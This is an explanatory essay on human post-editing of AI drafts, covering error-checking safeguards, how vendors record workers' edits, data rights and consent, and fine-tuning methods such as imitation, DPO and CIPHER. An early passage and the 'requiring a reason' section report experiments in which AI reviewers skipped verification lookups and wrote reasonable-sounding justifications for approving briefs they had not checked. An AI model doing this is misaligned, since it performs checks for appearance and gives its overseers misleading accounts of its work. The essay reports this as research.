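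Warnings did not help Lijo's AI reviewer. When instructed to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, the reviewer still made seven fewer lookups per brief than when it was given the true error rate.

#### Deciding before seeing the draft

A worker can't copy the AI's answer if she has to give her own before seeing it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research in which asking people to decide first made them rely less on an AI's recommendation when it was wrong, but doesn't give the size of the effect.

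People who have already committed to a judgment may also ignore good advice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and could revise their ratings after seeing an AI system's. They agreed noticeably less with AI ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. But they revised only 17% of their own ratings when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong. If post-editors behaved the same way, a bad draft would do less harm, but a good one would also help them less.

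The bigger problem is that writing a full reply before seeing the draft takes up most of the time the draft was supposed to save a support worker. A quicker version would require only the most important decision. Before the draft appears, the support worker would enter the number of days, and a doctor would say whether the patient needs to come in. That would take a few seconds per message, and most of the dangerous drafts in Chen and colleagues' study were wrong about urgency. The studies described here did not test this shorter version on drafted replies, so its effect on missed errors is unknown.

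#### Making claims easier to verify

Suppose the shop displays the relevant part of the refund policy next to each draft, and this halves the average time to find an error from 5 minutes to 2.5. In Lijo's model, at an error rate of 10%, the best checking time then falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and the share of drafts with an escaped error falls from 0.85% to 0.42%. At an error rate of 1%, the worker should check for longer than before (2.1 minutes instead of 0.8), because checking has become a better use of her time. These figures are calculated from the model, and Lijo did not test this prediction.

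Experiments suggest that how well people check an AI's answers depends on the kind of help they get. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared aids for checking answers against a document. People relied on the AI more and missed errors when a language model explained whether the answer was right. With an aid called TopK, which supplied information without judging the answer, they relied on the AI less and tended to reject too many answers. Liu and Gao also cite studies in which explanations increased over-reliance, except when the explanations made checking the answer easier than doing the task alone.

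For the support worker, this favours showing the sentence "Refunds within 30 days" over a message that the draft agrees with the policy. The message is quicker to read, but it leaves her with two AI outputs to trust and she still hasn't seen the policy. A third option is to highlight suspected errors. In the earlier experiments, this helped translators correct more of the planted errors but didn't reliably save them time.

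#### Requiring a reason for approval

Of the three safeguards, asking workers to explain each approval has the weakest evidence. None of the experiments described here compared people who had to give a reason with people who didn't.

Lijo's AI reviewers at least show how checking could fail, since some gave reasonable explanations for approving work they hadn't checked against the filings. When they knew that 2% of briefs were wrong, those that made at most one lookup all justified this with a written comparison of costs. In the test with the false 3% error rate, 26 of the 40 reviewers given the warning called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

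A support worker could do the same by typing "looks correct". It would be harder to skip the check if she had to enter something that isn't in the draft, such as the refund period from the policy page. But at Taobao's pace of roughly 24 seconds per message, a ten-second entry would add about 40% to the time each message takes. The shop could limit the extra time by asking for the entry only in replies that mention money or a deadline.

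## Are workers' edits recorded, and who may use them?

When the support worker changes 60 to 30, the shop will almost certainly keep the corrected reply, because the next worker may need to know what the customer was told. Whether it also keeps the draft depends on the software and its settings. Even if it keeps both, the company that trained the model often never sees them. Vendors describe these arrangements in their policies and manuals, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of what share of workers' edits is recorded.

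### Programming

Code editors can easily record edit pairs because programmers often correct a draft in the same program that showed it to them. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used data from people on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of its coding assistant, Copilot, to train its models unless they opt out. The data includes "Outputs accepted or modified by you", any ratings, the prompts and the code around the cursor, so GitHub can see what information the model had. GitHub does not say in its announcement how long it tracks a suggestion after a programmer accepts it. If she rewrites the code an hour later, the record may show only that she accepted it.

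The policy excludes customers of Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise, and any work in projects that an enterprise owns. A programmer at a bank will probably use one of the business plans, since the bank doesn't want its code in someone else's model. GitHub then learns nothing from her corrections. The policy still covers freelancers and small firms on individual plans, so it includes some professional work, but GitHub hasn't said how much.

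The missing corrections may be among the most useful. *Better AI Depends on Better Data* (2025), an announcement by the code-editor maker JetBrains, argues that AI tools trained on public code handle simple tasks but perform worse on complex professional projects. JetBrains wants to collect programmers' edit history along with their prompts and the AI's full responses. Together, these contain the edit pair and later changes to it. But collection is on by default only for people with free non-commercial licences, who mostly use them for learning, hobbies and open-source work. Everyone else, or their employer, has to agree first.

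Both companies started with internal data. JetBrains called its early results promising, and GitHub reports that training on data from employees of its parent company, Microsoft, raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, but neither gives figures. A higher acceptance rate could also mean the code looks more convincing, since programmers accept code with errors they haven't noticed.

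Google has drawn a similar line between individuals and businesses. The free version of its coding assistant collected "code edits" to improve Google's products, according to *Gemini CLI free tier privacy policy*, a thread on Google's developer forum. That service ended on 18 June 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, which directs users to a newer product, Antigravity. Under Antigravity's terms, quoted in *Antigravity data training opt out*, Google does not collect prompts and responses from people who use the product through its business services. The code editor Cursor also learns from its users' behaviour.

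Companies can also find edit pairs in their own project histories. If an agent commits its draft and a programmer then commits a correction, the history contains both. It doesn't record corrections she makes before the first commit.

### Customer service

Up to three companies could learn from a support worker's edit: the shop, the vendor of its help-desk software, and the maker of the language model, often a company such as OpenAI. The shop can correct its refund page and the vendor can change its instructions to the model, but the model's maker usually decides whether to retrain it.

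Help-desk products differ in what they record besides the message that went out. *The Einstein Audit and Feedback Data Model in Data Cloud* (Bhonsle, 2024) describes the most detailed log, which Salesforce offers. Microsoft's *Monitor Copilot responses in Dynamics 365 Customer Service* (2024) and Exotel's *Collect Feedback on AI Smart Replies* describe less detailed logs. Front's *Suggested replies sent with minor edits* defines a single statistic. Zendesk added approved suggestions to its log only in February (Zendesk, 2026).

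| Product | What it records besides the sent message | Shows what the agent changed? | When it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Prompt, draft, what the agent did with it, details of any edit | Yes | After the company turns it on |
| Microsoft | Generated emails, use of suggestions, ratings | No | If the administrator selects it |
| Exotel | Draft, customer's message, rating, reason | No | If the administrator turns on ratings |
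| Zendesk | Approved suggestion, agent's name | Unclear | Automatically |
| Front | Number of drafts sent with minor edits | Only that the change was small | Not stated |

When an agent accepts, edits or regenerates a draft, Salesforce treats that action as "implicit feedback", so the agent doesn't have to do anything extra. Its software sometimes changes the model's text before the agent sees it, for example by translating it, and stores the changed text separately. Without that stored text, someone comparing the model's output with the sent reply could mistake the translation for the agent's work.

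The company keeps the log in its own Salesforce storage. According to Salesforce's *Discover Insights from Einstein Generative AI Audit and Feedback Data*, the company can use it to build dashboards, improve prompts or tune a model, but somebody has to do that work. Salesforce's *Architecting AI Agent Auditing Systems in Agentforce* reports that the feature supports more than 500 customers. This is one of the few published figures on how widely companies keep such logs, and it doesn't show how many replies the logs cover or whether anyone reads them.

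Microsoft's standard report is much cruder. In the *Use Copilot analytics report*, a response counts as used when a worker copies text from it. A worker who copies the refund draft and corrects the wrong refund period therefore counts the same as one who sends it to the customer uncorrected.

Exotel lets agents mark a draft as good or bad and choose a reason, such as "wrong" or "outdated". Marking a draft "outdated" can help the shop find its old help page. But rating is optional, and agents can still use a reply they have marked as bad. If the worker marks the refund draft "wrong", Exotel's feedback table won't show whether she then sent 60 or 30. The record has a reason but no edit pair, a combination the four levels described earlier don't include.

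Front compares the draft with the sent text and counts an edit as minor if the two are more than 70% similar, based on the characters changed. The refund correction changes one of 48 characters, so the texts are about 98% similar and the correction counts as minor, like a deleted comma. But a product that calculates similarity must have both texts at some point, so when an edit pair is missing, the reason isn't always technical.

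It is unclear whether Zendesk's log keeps the AI's unedited draft. According to its help page, the log includes "the text of the suggestion that was approved", which could mean the draft or the agent's edited version. If it means the draft, a manager can compare it with the message in the ticket. Otherwise, the log only repeats what the customer received.

Managers have wanted this information for some time. In *Agent feedback in Copilot auto assist*, a post on Zendesk's customer forum, Metzdorf (2025) complained that agents' ratings apparently went only to Zendesk, so Metzdorf's company couldn't use them to correct its own instructions. The company had built an app that sent agents' comments and screenshots to a spreadsheet. A Zendesk product manager replied in January 2026 that administrators would be able to see the ratings at some point, but that other priorities came first. The product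 manager also promised that the coming log would show "what was edited".

#### Learning from old replies

Some corrections influence later drafts without anyone comparing them with anything. According to Zendesk's *About auto assist*, the assistant can base a new draft on similar tickets that agents have solved. If a worker corrected the refund period in one of those tickets, the next draft may contain the correct period.

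But Zendesk's assistant uses old tickets only when it finds no relevant help article or company procedure. If the 60 days came from an outdated help page, the assistant will keep using that page, however many times workers correct the result. Old tickets can also contain errors that workers missed. If a worker sent "60 days" and the customer was satisfied, the ticket looks as successful as any other.

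#### What reaches the model's maker

Usually, very little information about workers' edits reaches the companies that make the language models. Salesforce's *Follow the Response Journey* describes an agreement under which OpenAI keeps neither the prompt nor the draft, so OpenAI would have nothing to compare an edit with. Under Zendesk's *AI Services Addendum*, makers of language models may use a customer's data only to provide and secure the service. Zendesk's overview of its AI policies explains that Zendesk may train its own models on the data if the customer allows it.

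Microsoft does not share customers' prompts and responses with OpenAI for training. It uses them for its own models only if the customer's administrator opts in, and only customers in the US region can do so. Twilio makes a similar promise for AI-drafted summaries of calls. Its *AI Nutrition Facts for Agent Copilot (Public Beta)* (2024) states that suppliers' base models are not trained on customer data.

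### Translation

A translation memory stores each source segment, usually a sentence, with the translator's final version, which normally replaces any machine draft. An agency that kept the machine drafts in a separate file could pair each draft with its final version by matching the source segments.

A translation memory is valuable even without the drafts. For decades, developers have trained statistical and neural translation systems on large collections of source sentences and translators' finished work, even where nobody kept the translators' edits.

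Ownership of translation memories has long been disputed. Agency contracts typically require translators to hand over the memory along with the translation. Smith (2009) asked whether agencies that demand this are the legal owners, at a time when memories had become assets that companies could buy, sell and license separately. In Francisco Pavez's forum thread *Who owns the translation memory?* (2015), one translator claimed rights in an updated memory that a client wanted, and another replied that translators own only the segments they edited. That rule is awkward to apply to post-editing, because it is unclear what a translator would own in a sentence where she changed one digit, or in one that she spent two minutes checking and left unchanged.

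An article on the European Commission's knowledge centre for translation still raises the question of whether a translation belongs to the translator, the agency or the client. In practice, the contract often determines who holds the file. Copyright owners can't always control who trains on a translation. Japanese law, for example, lets developers analyse many copyrighted works as data without the owner's permission.

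### Medicine

Hospitals keep the final version of a note or reply because it becomes part of the patient's record. Companies that sell drafting software can also keep each AI draft paired with its edited version. Abridge, which drafts notes from recorded medical visits, has worked with data from 30,000 clinical encounters. But clinicians' edits to real patients' notes and messages are not public.

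Outside researchers therefore have to use substitutes for real edit pairs. Seegmiller and colleagues compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had already written, and Chen and colleagues had oncologists edit drafts for invented patients. A company with real edit pairs could check whether either substitute resembles everyday work, but other researchers would be unable to verify its answer.

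### Why edits go unused

Confidentiality is the most obvious reason not to train on workers' edits. When a worker edits a draft involving a bank's code or a patient's messages, both the draft and the corrected version contain the same secrets as the original. Vendors promise not to train on customer data, including corrections, partly because customers would otherwise not buy the product.

A customer can't learn much from ownership clauses alone about who may use workers' edits. *Key Considerations When Allowing a Vendor to Train Its AI Models* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises companies to check what rights the vendor gets to use and keep the data. For example, under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, users own their prompts and the AI's output but give GitHub a licence to train on both unless they opt out. Zendesk's customers also own their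 prompts and output, but the makers of the language models get no licence to train on them.

Privacy law adds conditions when an edit contains personal data. For users in the European Economic Area and Britain, GitHub relies on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent but gives people a right to object. Customer-service edits also involve the customer, who may not know there was a draft. Companies can remove personal details before training, as Zendesk does for models that other customers might use, but this can also remove the correction. If a worker corrects a customer's name in a draft, replacing both the wrong and right names with the same placeholder makes the two texts identical.

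Deleting data doesn't fully undo its use. JetBrains (2025) keeps detailed data for a year, and after deleting the data, it may continue to use a model trained on it.

Other edits go unused because the software never connects them to the draft. A support agent may copy a suggestion into a separate email program and correct it there, or a programmer may fix a function in a different editor. Connecting the versions, storing them and working out what each change means all cost money. If workers mention errors in the refund page, a small shop may reasonably decide that correcting the page each time is cheaper than tracking edits.

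### Should workers be told, asked or paid?

Workers often have no say in what happens to their edits. At Microsoft, the customer's administrator decides whether to share data with Microsoft, whose staff may then read it. Zendesk's contract with the company that buys its software requires that company to tell the public about the AI where the law requires it, but does not separately require anyone to tell agents how their corrections will be used.

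JetBrains' *Product Data Collection and Usage Notice* (2026) describes two ways for a company to take part in data collection. An administrator can allow collection, and the editor then asks each programmer for consent. Alternatively, the company can sign a contract with JetBrains, in which case the setting covers everyone and "cannot be adjusted individually". A programmer who objects would then have to raise it with her employer.

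Individual GitHub users can opt out, but only for their whole account. heise online's *Only with opt-out* reports that users wanted to choose project by project. The lack of that choice matters most to freelancers, who may be happy to share edits to their own code but have promised a client to keep other code secret. Freelancers can also turn down a contract, at least in principle. The American Translators Association's *Unraveling Translation Service Contracts* reports that some translators refused to sign because of "spy clauses", which let a client inspect their computer. An agency that wanted a full record of edits made on a translator's own machine might need similar access.

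Companies that offer something in return for data don't necessarily give it to the person doing the editing. JetBrains offered companies willing to share data a limited number of software licences for free, so the employer saves the money. Some GitHub users asked for a discount in exchange for helping improve models that GitHub sells.

The case against paying workers extra for the use of their edits is that they already earn a wage for correcting drafts, and that any single edit is worth very little. GitHub also argues that everyone benefits from better models. But the benefits can be uneven. At the software company Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, the best support agents' chats helped train an assistant that mainly helped weaker agents. A translator paid by the word has another reason to object, because her corrections could help build an engine that leaves her with less work.

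Much of the disagreement is about whether workers' wages also cover the use of their edits for training. An employer can argue that it paid for the corrected text and may use it however it likes. A worker can respond that she agreed to correct a refund reply, and that teaching a model to write thousands more is a different job.

If companies did pay workers for their edits, the payment method would affect the edits they got. A fee for every edit would reward workers for changing wording that was already right, which the translation students did in a third of their edits even without pay. It would also give nothing to a worker who checked the refund policy and found the draft correct. A flat payment for taking part would avoid both problems, though it would pay careless editors as much as careful ones.

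## How can an edit be turned into a training signal?

Suppose the shop has kept the refund correction and has the right to train on it. A developer still has to put the two texts into a form that a training program can use. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe every such record with three letters:

- *x* is the context, here the customer's question and any documents the model saw.
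- *y* is the draft: "You can get a refund within 60 days of delivery."
- *y′* is the edited version: "You can get a refund within 30 days of delivery."

If the worker changes nothing, *y′* is the same as *y*.

### Three signals in one correction

This record contains three kinds of feedback, which researchers usually study separately.

| Signal | In the refund example | What training does with it | What an unedited draft adds |
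|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The 30-day reply is a good answer | Makes the model more likely to write it | One more target |
| Preference | The 30-day reply is better than the 60-day one | Makes it more likely relative to the draft | Nothing, because there is no second text |
| Cost | One word in ten needed changing | Favours replies that need few changes | A cost of zero |

The last column matters because workers leave many drafts unedited. At Taobao, agents who used a suggestion sent it unchanged about four times out of five. Preference learning would get no training signal from those chats, while the other two methods would count them as successes, even if the agent hadn't read the suggestion.

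Preference data usually comes from paid annotators, who pick the better of two model outputs. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) say in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that this works poorly for translation, citing a 2018 study in which such choices were less reliable than ratings on a five-point scale. One translation may read better while the other is more exact, and annotators have to decide which matters more. A post-editor doesn't face this choice, because she writes the second text to improve on the first.

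### Imitating the edited version

Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write *y′* when it sees *x*. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the formula has one term for each token:

loss = −Σ log π(*y′ₜ* | *x*, *y′₁* … *y′ₜ₋₁*)

- π is the model in training, and π(A | B) is the probability it gives to A after reading B.
- *y′ₜ* is token number *t* of the edited version, and *y′₁* … *y′ₜ₋₁* are the tokens before it.
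- Σ adds up the terms for all the tokens.
- log is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the minus sign makes the loss positive, and training tries to reduce it.

Suppose that after "You can get a refund within", the model gives "60" a probability of 80% and "30" a probability of 10%. The token "30" then adds −log 0.1, or 2.3, to the loss. If training raises its probability to 90%, the token adds only 0.1. The other nine words add little if the model already expected them.

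The draft *y* doesn't appear in this formula, so imitation works even if the company threw the draft away. But as Berger and colleagues point out, imitation doesn't use the editor's judgement about which words were wrong. In earlier work, they recovered some of that judgement by comparing the model's current output with the post-edit, token by token, and lowering the probability of tokens that appeared only in the output.

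### Preferring it to the draft

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both texts:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(*y′* | *x*) ÷ π_ref(*y′* | *x*)] − β log [π(*y* | *x*) ÷ π_ref(*y* | *x*)] )

- π(*y′* | *x*) and π(*y* | *x*) are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the whole edited version and the whole draft.
- π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Dividing by its probabilities shows how much training has changed each one.
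- β is a positive number, for example 0.1. The larger it is, the closer the model stays to the frozen copy.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the 30-day reply and halves that of the 60-day reply, the loss falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1. The words "You can get a refund within" are the same in both replies and cancel out, so the signal comes from the number and whatever follows it.

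But the loss also falls to 0.63 if the probability of the 30-day reply drops to half and that of the 60-day reply to an eighth, because the loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. The model would then be less likely than before to give the right answer, and the lost probability would have gone to replies that nobody has compared with anything.

Berger and colleagues ran into a related problem when they trained a translation model on real post-edits. They had 7,000 English–German examples from Wikipedia and 9,290 English–Russian ones from Microsoft Office. For preference learning, they used a variant of DPO that aims for a gap of a fixed size, where DPO always rewards a wider one. XCOMET-XXL, a model that scores translations automatically, gave these results:

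| Training | English–German | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| Imitation only | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Preference only | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| Both together | 97.5 | 93.7 |
| Imitation first, then both together | 97.6 | 94.8 |
| The human post-edits themselves | 97.0 | 93.8 |

The untrained model often translated its instructions into Russian and ignored the source text. Preference learning changed the ranking of good and bad translations, but when both started out unlikely, both stayed unlikely. Imitation first taught the model to produce translations, which preference learning could then refine. The final model got a higher automatic score than the post-edits it had learned from, though human readers might disagree.

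### Counting the edits

To use the third signal, a developer trains a separate model to predict how much editing a draft will need, then uses reinforcement learning to train the drafting model to write replies that are predicted to need little editing. This requires the context, the draft and a measure of how much was edited, such as the number of changed words, but not the edited text.

Like HTER, the cost signal gives all edits the same weight, so training on it alone would do more to reduce the need for the colleague's tone rewrite than for the refund correction.

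### From repair models to machine-made edits

The oldest way to train on edits is automatic post-editing, which goes back to a 1994 paper by Knight and Chander. Researchers leave the translation system unchanged and train a second model to read the source and the draft and write a corrected version. This suits anyone who buys translations from a system they can't retrain. It often worked well on drafts from statistical systems, but neural systems left fewer errors that a second model could easily repair, and some studies then found only marginal gains.

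Adaptive systems instead update themselves after each correction, so a term the translator fixes in the first paragraph can be correct in the third. In 2018, Negri and colleagues described a version of automatic post-editing that learned this way.

Both approaches need a supply of edits. *LangMark* (2025), a dataset from the translation company Welocalize and Duke University, contains 206,983 examples across seven target languages, each with an English source text, a neural machine translation and a human post-edit. The texts are marketing material from the software company Smartsheet, and the editors were specialists with more than five years' experience. The machine translations are often correct in general but wrong in context. For example, the engine translated a business "pitch" into German as if the word meant tar.

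The dataset's creators asked eight language models to repair a sample of these drafts, giving each model 20 similar sentences with their approved translations as examples. GPT-4o did best, but it brought the drafts closer to the human versions in only six of the seven languages. Other models made the text worse more often, partly by changing sentences that the human editors had left alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised more of the faulty sentences than GPT-4o but scored lower because of such changes.

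These models date from 2024, and measuring similarity to a single human version can penalize different wording that is just as good. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, had three professional translators rank English–Korean translations from best (1) to worst (5). Post-edits by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from the same year, had an average rank of 2.4, compared with 2.6 for human post-edits. If a model can repair drafts about as well as people, developers can also train other models on its repairs.

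The AI company Cohere did this for a translation model that it released in 2026. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, explain that human post-edits are scarce and hard to collect in large numbers. They generated preference pairs with three models:

1. The model in training translates a document.
2. A second model marks the errors. If it finds none, the document is too easy and drops out.
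3. A third model corrects the marked errors.
4. Marking and correcting continue until no major error remains, or for at most ten rounds.

DPO then treats the original draft as the worse text and the corrected draft as the better one. Because the model in training wrote the draft, each pair targets a mistake that this model makes. This was important because, after its first round of training, the model already translated more than 90% of the available documents without major errors. The DPO step raised its quality score from 76.2% to 80.1%, but it also used some other preference data, and another language model did the scoring.

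The quality of a model's edits depends on the model's abilities. In a later step, Kocmi and colleagues used a language model's scores as the reward for reinforcement learning, and performance in some less common languages got worse because the scoring model was weak in them. A stronger model also can't supply knowledge that only the workers have, so it could correct the shop's draft only if somebody had given it the refund policy.

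#### Reusing old edits

Human edits are scarcest outside the most common language pairs. In *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025), only English–German had enough post-edits for training. Companies with many edits often collected them on drafts from an older system, whose mistakes the current model may no longer make.

*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Amazon's translations into Hindi and Turkish. The old post-edits were mostly worse than the new model's own translations, but they still followed Amazon's style guide better. Imitating them would teach the model their weaknesses along with their style. DPO could also raise the probability of a post-edit that was worse than the model's own translation.

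Dhaipule and colleagues therefore changed the training in three ways. They lowered the probability of both the old draft and its post-edit, but lowered the draft's more. They added a penalty that applied whenever the model became less likely to write its own original translation. Finally, they limited how far the model's predictions could shift at each token.

For Hindi, training with the method on about 24,000 post-edits that mainly changed style or punctuation raised the share of test sentences that passed all seven of an AI judge's quality checks by 14.9 percentage points. Professional translators who checked 2,000 of the sentences found a similar gain of 13.8 points. Plain imitation raised the share passing the AI judge's checks by 1.8 points, and DPO did not measurably change it. For Turkish, where the edits were unfiltered, the method's gain on the AI judge's checks was 4.6 points.

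The Hindi gains were almost entirely in style and fluency. The share of sentences that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points according to the AI judge and 3.5 according to the translators. Translators already find errors hard to spot when the text is fluent, so drafts that read better but are slightly less accurate may be harder to edit.

### Edits that only improve the draft

Imitation works best if the edited reply *y′* is close to ideal, but workers in a hurry often fix the worst problem and leave the rest. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that only requires *y′* to be better than the draft *y*.

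They assume that each reply has a value *R* to the user, which the model never sees. If *y\** is the best possible reply, an edit is "α-informative" when:

*R*(*y′*) − *R*(*y*) ≥ α × [*R*(*y\**) − *R*(*y*)]

The number α is the minimum share of the possible improvement that the edit must achieve. Suppose a draft is worth 40 points, the best reply 90 and the edited version 60. The edit gains 20 of a possible 50 points, so it satisfies the condition for any α up to 0.4. Imitation would train the model to reproduce the 60-point reply, whereas coactive learning uses the edit only as evidence that the edited version is better than the draft.

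Some edits will fall short of this standard or even make the draft worse. Tucker and colleagues count the shortfall as noise and prove a limit on how far the model's replies fall below the best ones on average:

average distance from the best reply ≤ (average noise + average ranking loss) ÷ α

The ranking loss is the value the system loses by ranking one reply above a better one. Halving α doubles the limit, so smaller improvements slow learning but don't prevent it. If both the noise and the ranking loss shrink towards zero, the replies approach the best possible ones, even though no worker has written one.

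The model writes a draft, the user improves it, and the program stores the two versions as a pair. After each batch, typically of 64 pairs, the program updates the model with one DPO step. The model therefore learns from its current mistakes, which avoids Amazon's problem with old edits.

Tucker and colleagues used a second, better-trained model as the editor because collecting edits from people would have cost too much. They tested models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on summarising Reddit posts and answering requests as an assistant. The models improved even when the editor rewrote only the last five tokens of a summary or the last ten of an answer.

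In another test, the editor had to return an edit even if it couldn't improve the draft. By the end, more than 35% of the summarisation edits and more than 45% of the assistant edits made the text worse, yet the models still improved. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the untrained model's 67% of the time, whether or not the training data included these bad edits. When the model was trained instead on correct comparisons between two of its own outputs, GPT-4 preferred its summaries only 56% of the time.

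This tolerance of bad edits is encouraging but limited. When the simulated editor couldn't improve a draft, it returned the best of its failed attempts, so many of the bad edits were probably only slightly worse than the draft. A support worker who "corrects" 30 days to 60 makes a much larger error, and a colleague with the same outdated policy sheet would repeat it.

### Writing the preference down

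All these methods change the model itself. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, leave the model unchanged and put what they learn into its instructions. Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a user's edits follow from preferences that someone could write down, such as "bullet points, brief". Their algorithm for finding these preferences, CIPHER, works as follows:

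1. When a new request arrives, the program finds the most similar past requests, for example the closest five.
2. A language model combines the preferences stored with them into one description.
3. The model writes a draft with this description in its prompt, and the user edits it.
4. If the user changed more than a set amount, the model writes down a preference that would explain the edit. Otherwise, the program keeps the description it used.
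5. The program stores the result for future requests.

Gao and colleagues tested this on 200 documents to summarise and 200 emails to write. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and also simulated the user. The user's preferences depended on the type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a children's story for news articles. The model had to infer both the preferences and when each applied.

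| Average edits per text, in tokens | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 | 156 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 165 | 42 |
| True preferences given in the prompt | 33 | 9 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. When the program instead inferred one description of the user's preferences from the early edits and used it for everything, summaries needed more editing than with no learning. For example, a preference for bullet points makes a summary worse when the reader wants a story.

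In a small test with people, seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, each with one from CIPHER and one from the best competing method, which put past edits directly in the prompt. The majority preferred CIPHER's summary in 73% of the pairs. Three people then edited summaries to match a given preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preferences in the prompt.

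A written preference helps oversight because people can read and change it. If the program inferred "refunds are available within 30 days", a manager could check that sentence against the policy, but nobody can check a change in a model's billions of parameters this way. Gao and colleagues also note that retraining a model can undo the safety testing it has passed.

But these tests concerned style and format, so they don't show whether the method can learn facts. The refund correction changes only one word, so if the program ignores edits that small in the fourth step, it will learn nothing from the most important change the worker made.

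### Thorough and partial editors

Which signal should a developer use? Misra and colleagues tried to answer this mathematically. They first define an ideal model, π\*, as the one whose replies need the fewest edits on average, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They then make two assumptions about the user. If *q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) is the probability that the user turns *y* into *y′*, the first is:

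*q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) ÷ *q*(*y* | *x*, *y′*) = π\*(*y′* | *x*) ÷ π\*(*y* | *x*)

Users tend to edit towards better replies, and this tendency is stronger when the improvement is larger. For example, if the ideal model is nine times as likely to write the 30-day reply as the 60-day one, a user is nine times as likely to change 60 to 30 as 30 to 60.

The second assumption is that the user has at least probability γ of turning any draft directly into the best reply. γ is higher for more thorough editors. Together, the two assumptions imply that editing brings the texts closer to the ideal on average. If γ is 0.25, the edited replies are at most 75% as far from the ideal as the drafts were, measured by the difference in probabilities.

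The "ideal" model here is the one whose drafts workers edit least, whether or not those drafts are accurate. If every worker believed that the refund period was 60 days, the ideal model would write 60, even if that were wrong. The original model would already count as ideal if nobody ever changed a draft.

#### What the theorems guarantee

Each of the three signals has its own theorem. The theorems also assume that the model can represent the ideal, and under each of them, halving the remaining error takes roughly four times as many edits.

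**Imitation.** With enough edits, the model learns to write like the edited texts. It still falls short of the ideal by an amount that depends on 1 − γ and on how far the original model was from the ideal. More edits of the same drafts can't close this gap, so imitation works well when the editors are thorough or the original model was already good.

With enough preference pairs, DPO can get as close to the ideal as the developer wants, even with partial editors. The number of pairs needed depends on coverage. If the trained model starts to write kinds of replies that were rare in the drafts and edits, the pairs provide little information about them.

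Learning from the number of edits can also get arbitrarily close, and the proof doesn't use the two assumptions about users. The method works best when a simple rule predicts the number of edits and the original model already writes good replies fairly often.

Misra and colleagues also prove that repeated rounds can overcome the limit on imitation. The developer trains on the edits, lets users edit the new model's drafts, and trains again. Apart from errors due to limited data, with γ at 0.25 each round leaves at most 75% of the previous distance, so at most about 24% would remain after five rounds. Partial edits are more useful if the shop keeps retraining than if it trains once on an old log.

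#### What happened in the simulation

The experiments used the same kinds of summaries and emails as Gao and colleagues' study. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, wrote the drafts, and another language model, Qwen 3 32B, **simulated every user**. The thorough editor applied all the preferences for each type of document, while the partial editor applied a few picked at random each time.

Misra and colleagues trained models on 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails from each editor, then tested them on 200 new texts. The thorough editor edited all the test drafts, including those from models that had learned from the partial editor. The table shows edit distance divided by draft length, so lower is better.

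| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor's data | Summaries, partial editor's data | Emails, thorough editor's data | Emails, partial editor's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

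For summaries, imitation worked much as the theorem predicts. It cut the edit cost from 0.95 to 0.54 with the thorough editor's data, but barely changed it with the partial editor's. For emails, the difference was small.

DPO did equally well on emails with either editor's data, which also fits the theory. But on summaries, the model did worse after DPO on the thorough editor's data than with no training. This is consistent with the theorems if coverage was poor, but Misra and colleagues didn't measure coverage. They found that models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so they cut off the repetition before scoring. They didn't test learning from cost because it was too difficult to implement.

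Training with imitation and DPO together gave by far the best summaries, in line with Berger and colleagues' results on real translations. But for emails, when trained on the partial editor's data, the combination did no better than no training, while DPO alone did well. A developer choosing a method in advance could easily choose the wrong one.

#### Choosing during use

The alternative is to keep all three trained models and let users' edits decide between them. The program tries each model once. From then on, it uses whichever has the lowest value of:

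average edit cost so far − *b* × √(log *t* ÷ *N*)

Here *t* is the number of drafts so far, *N* is the number of times the program has used this model, and *b* controls how much the program experiments. A model with few trials gets a large deduction, so the program will try it again even after a bad start. As evidence builds up, the program increasingly uses the model whose drafts need the least editing.

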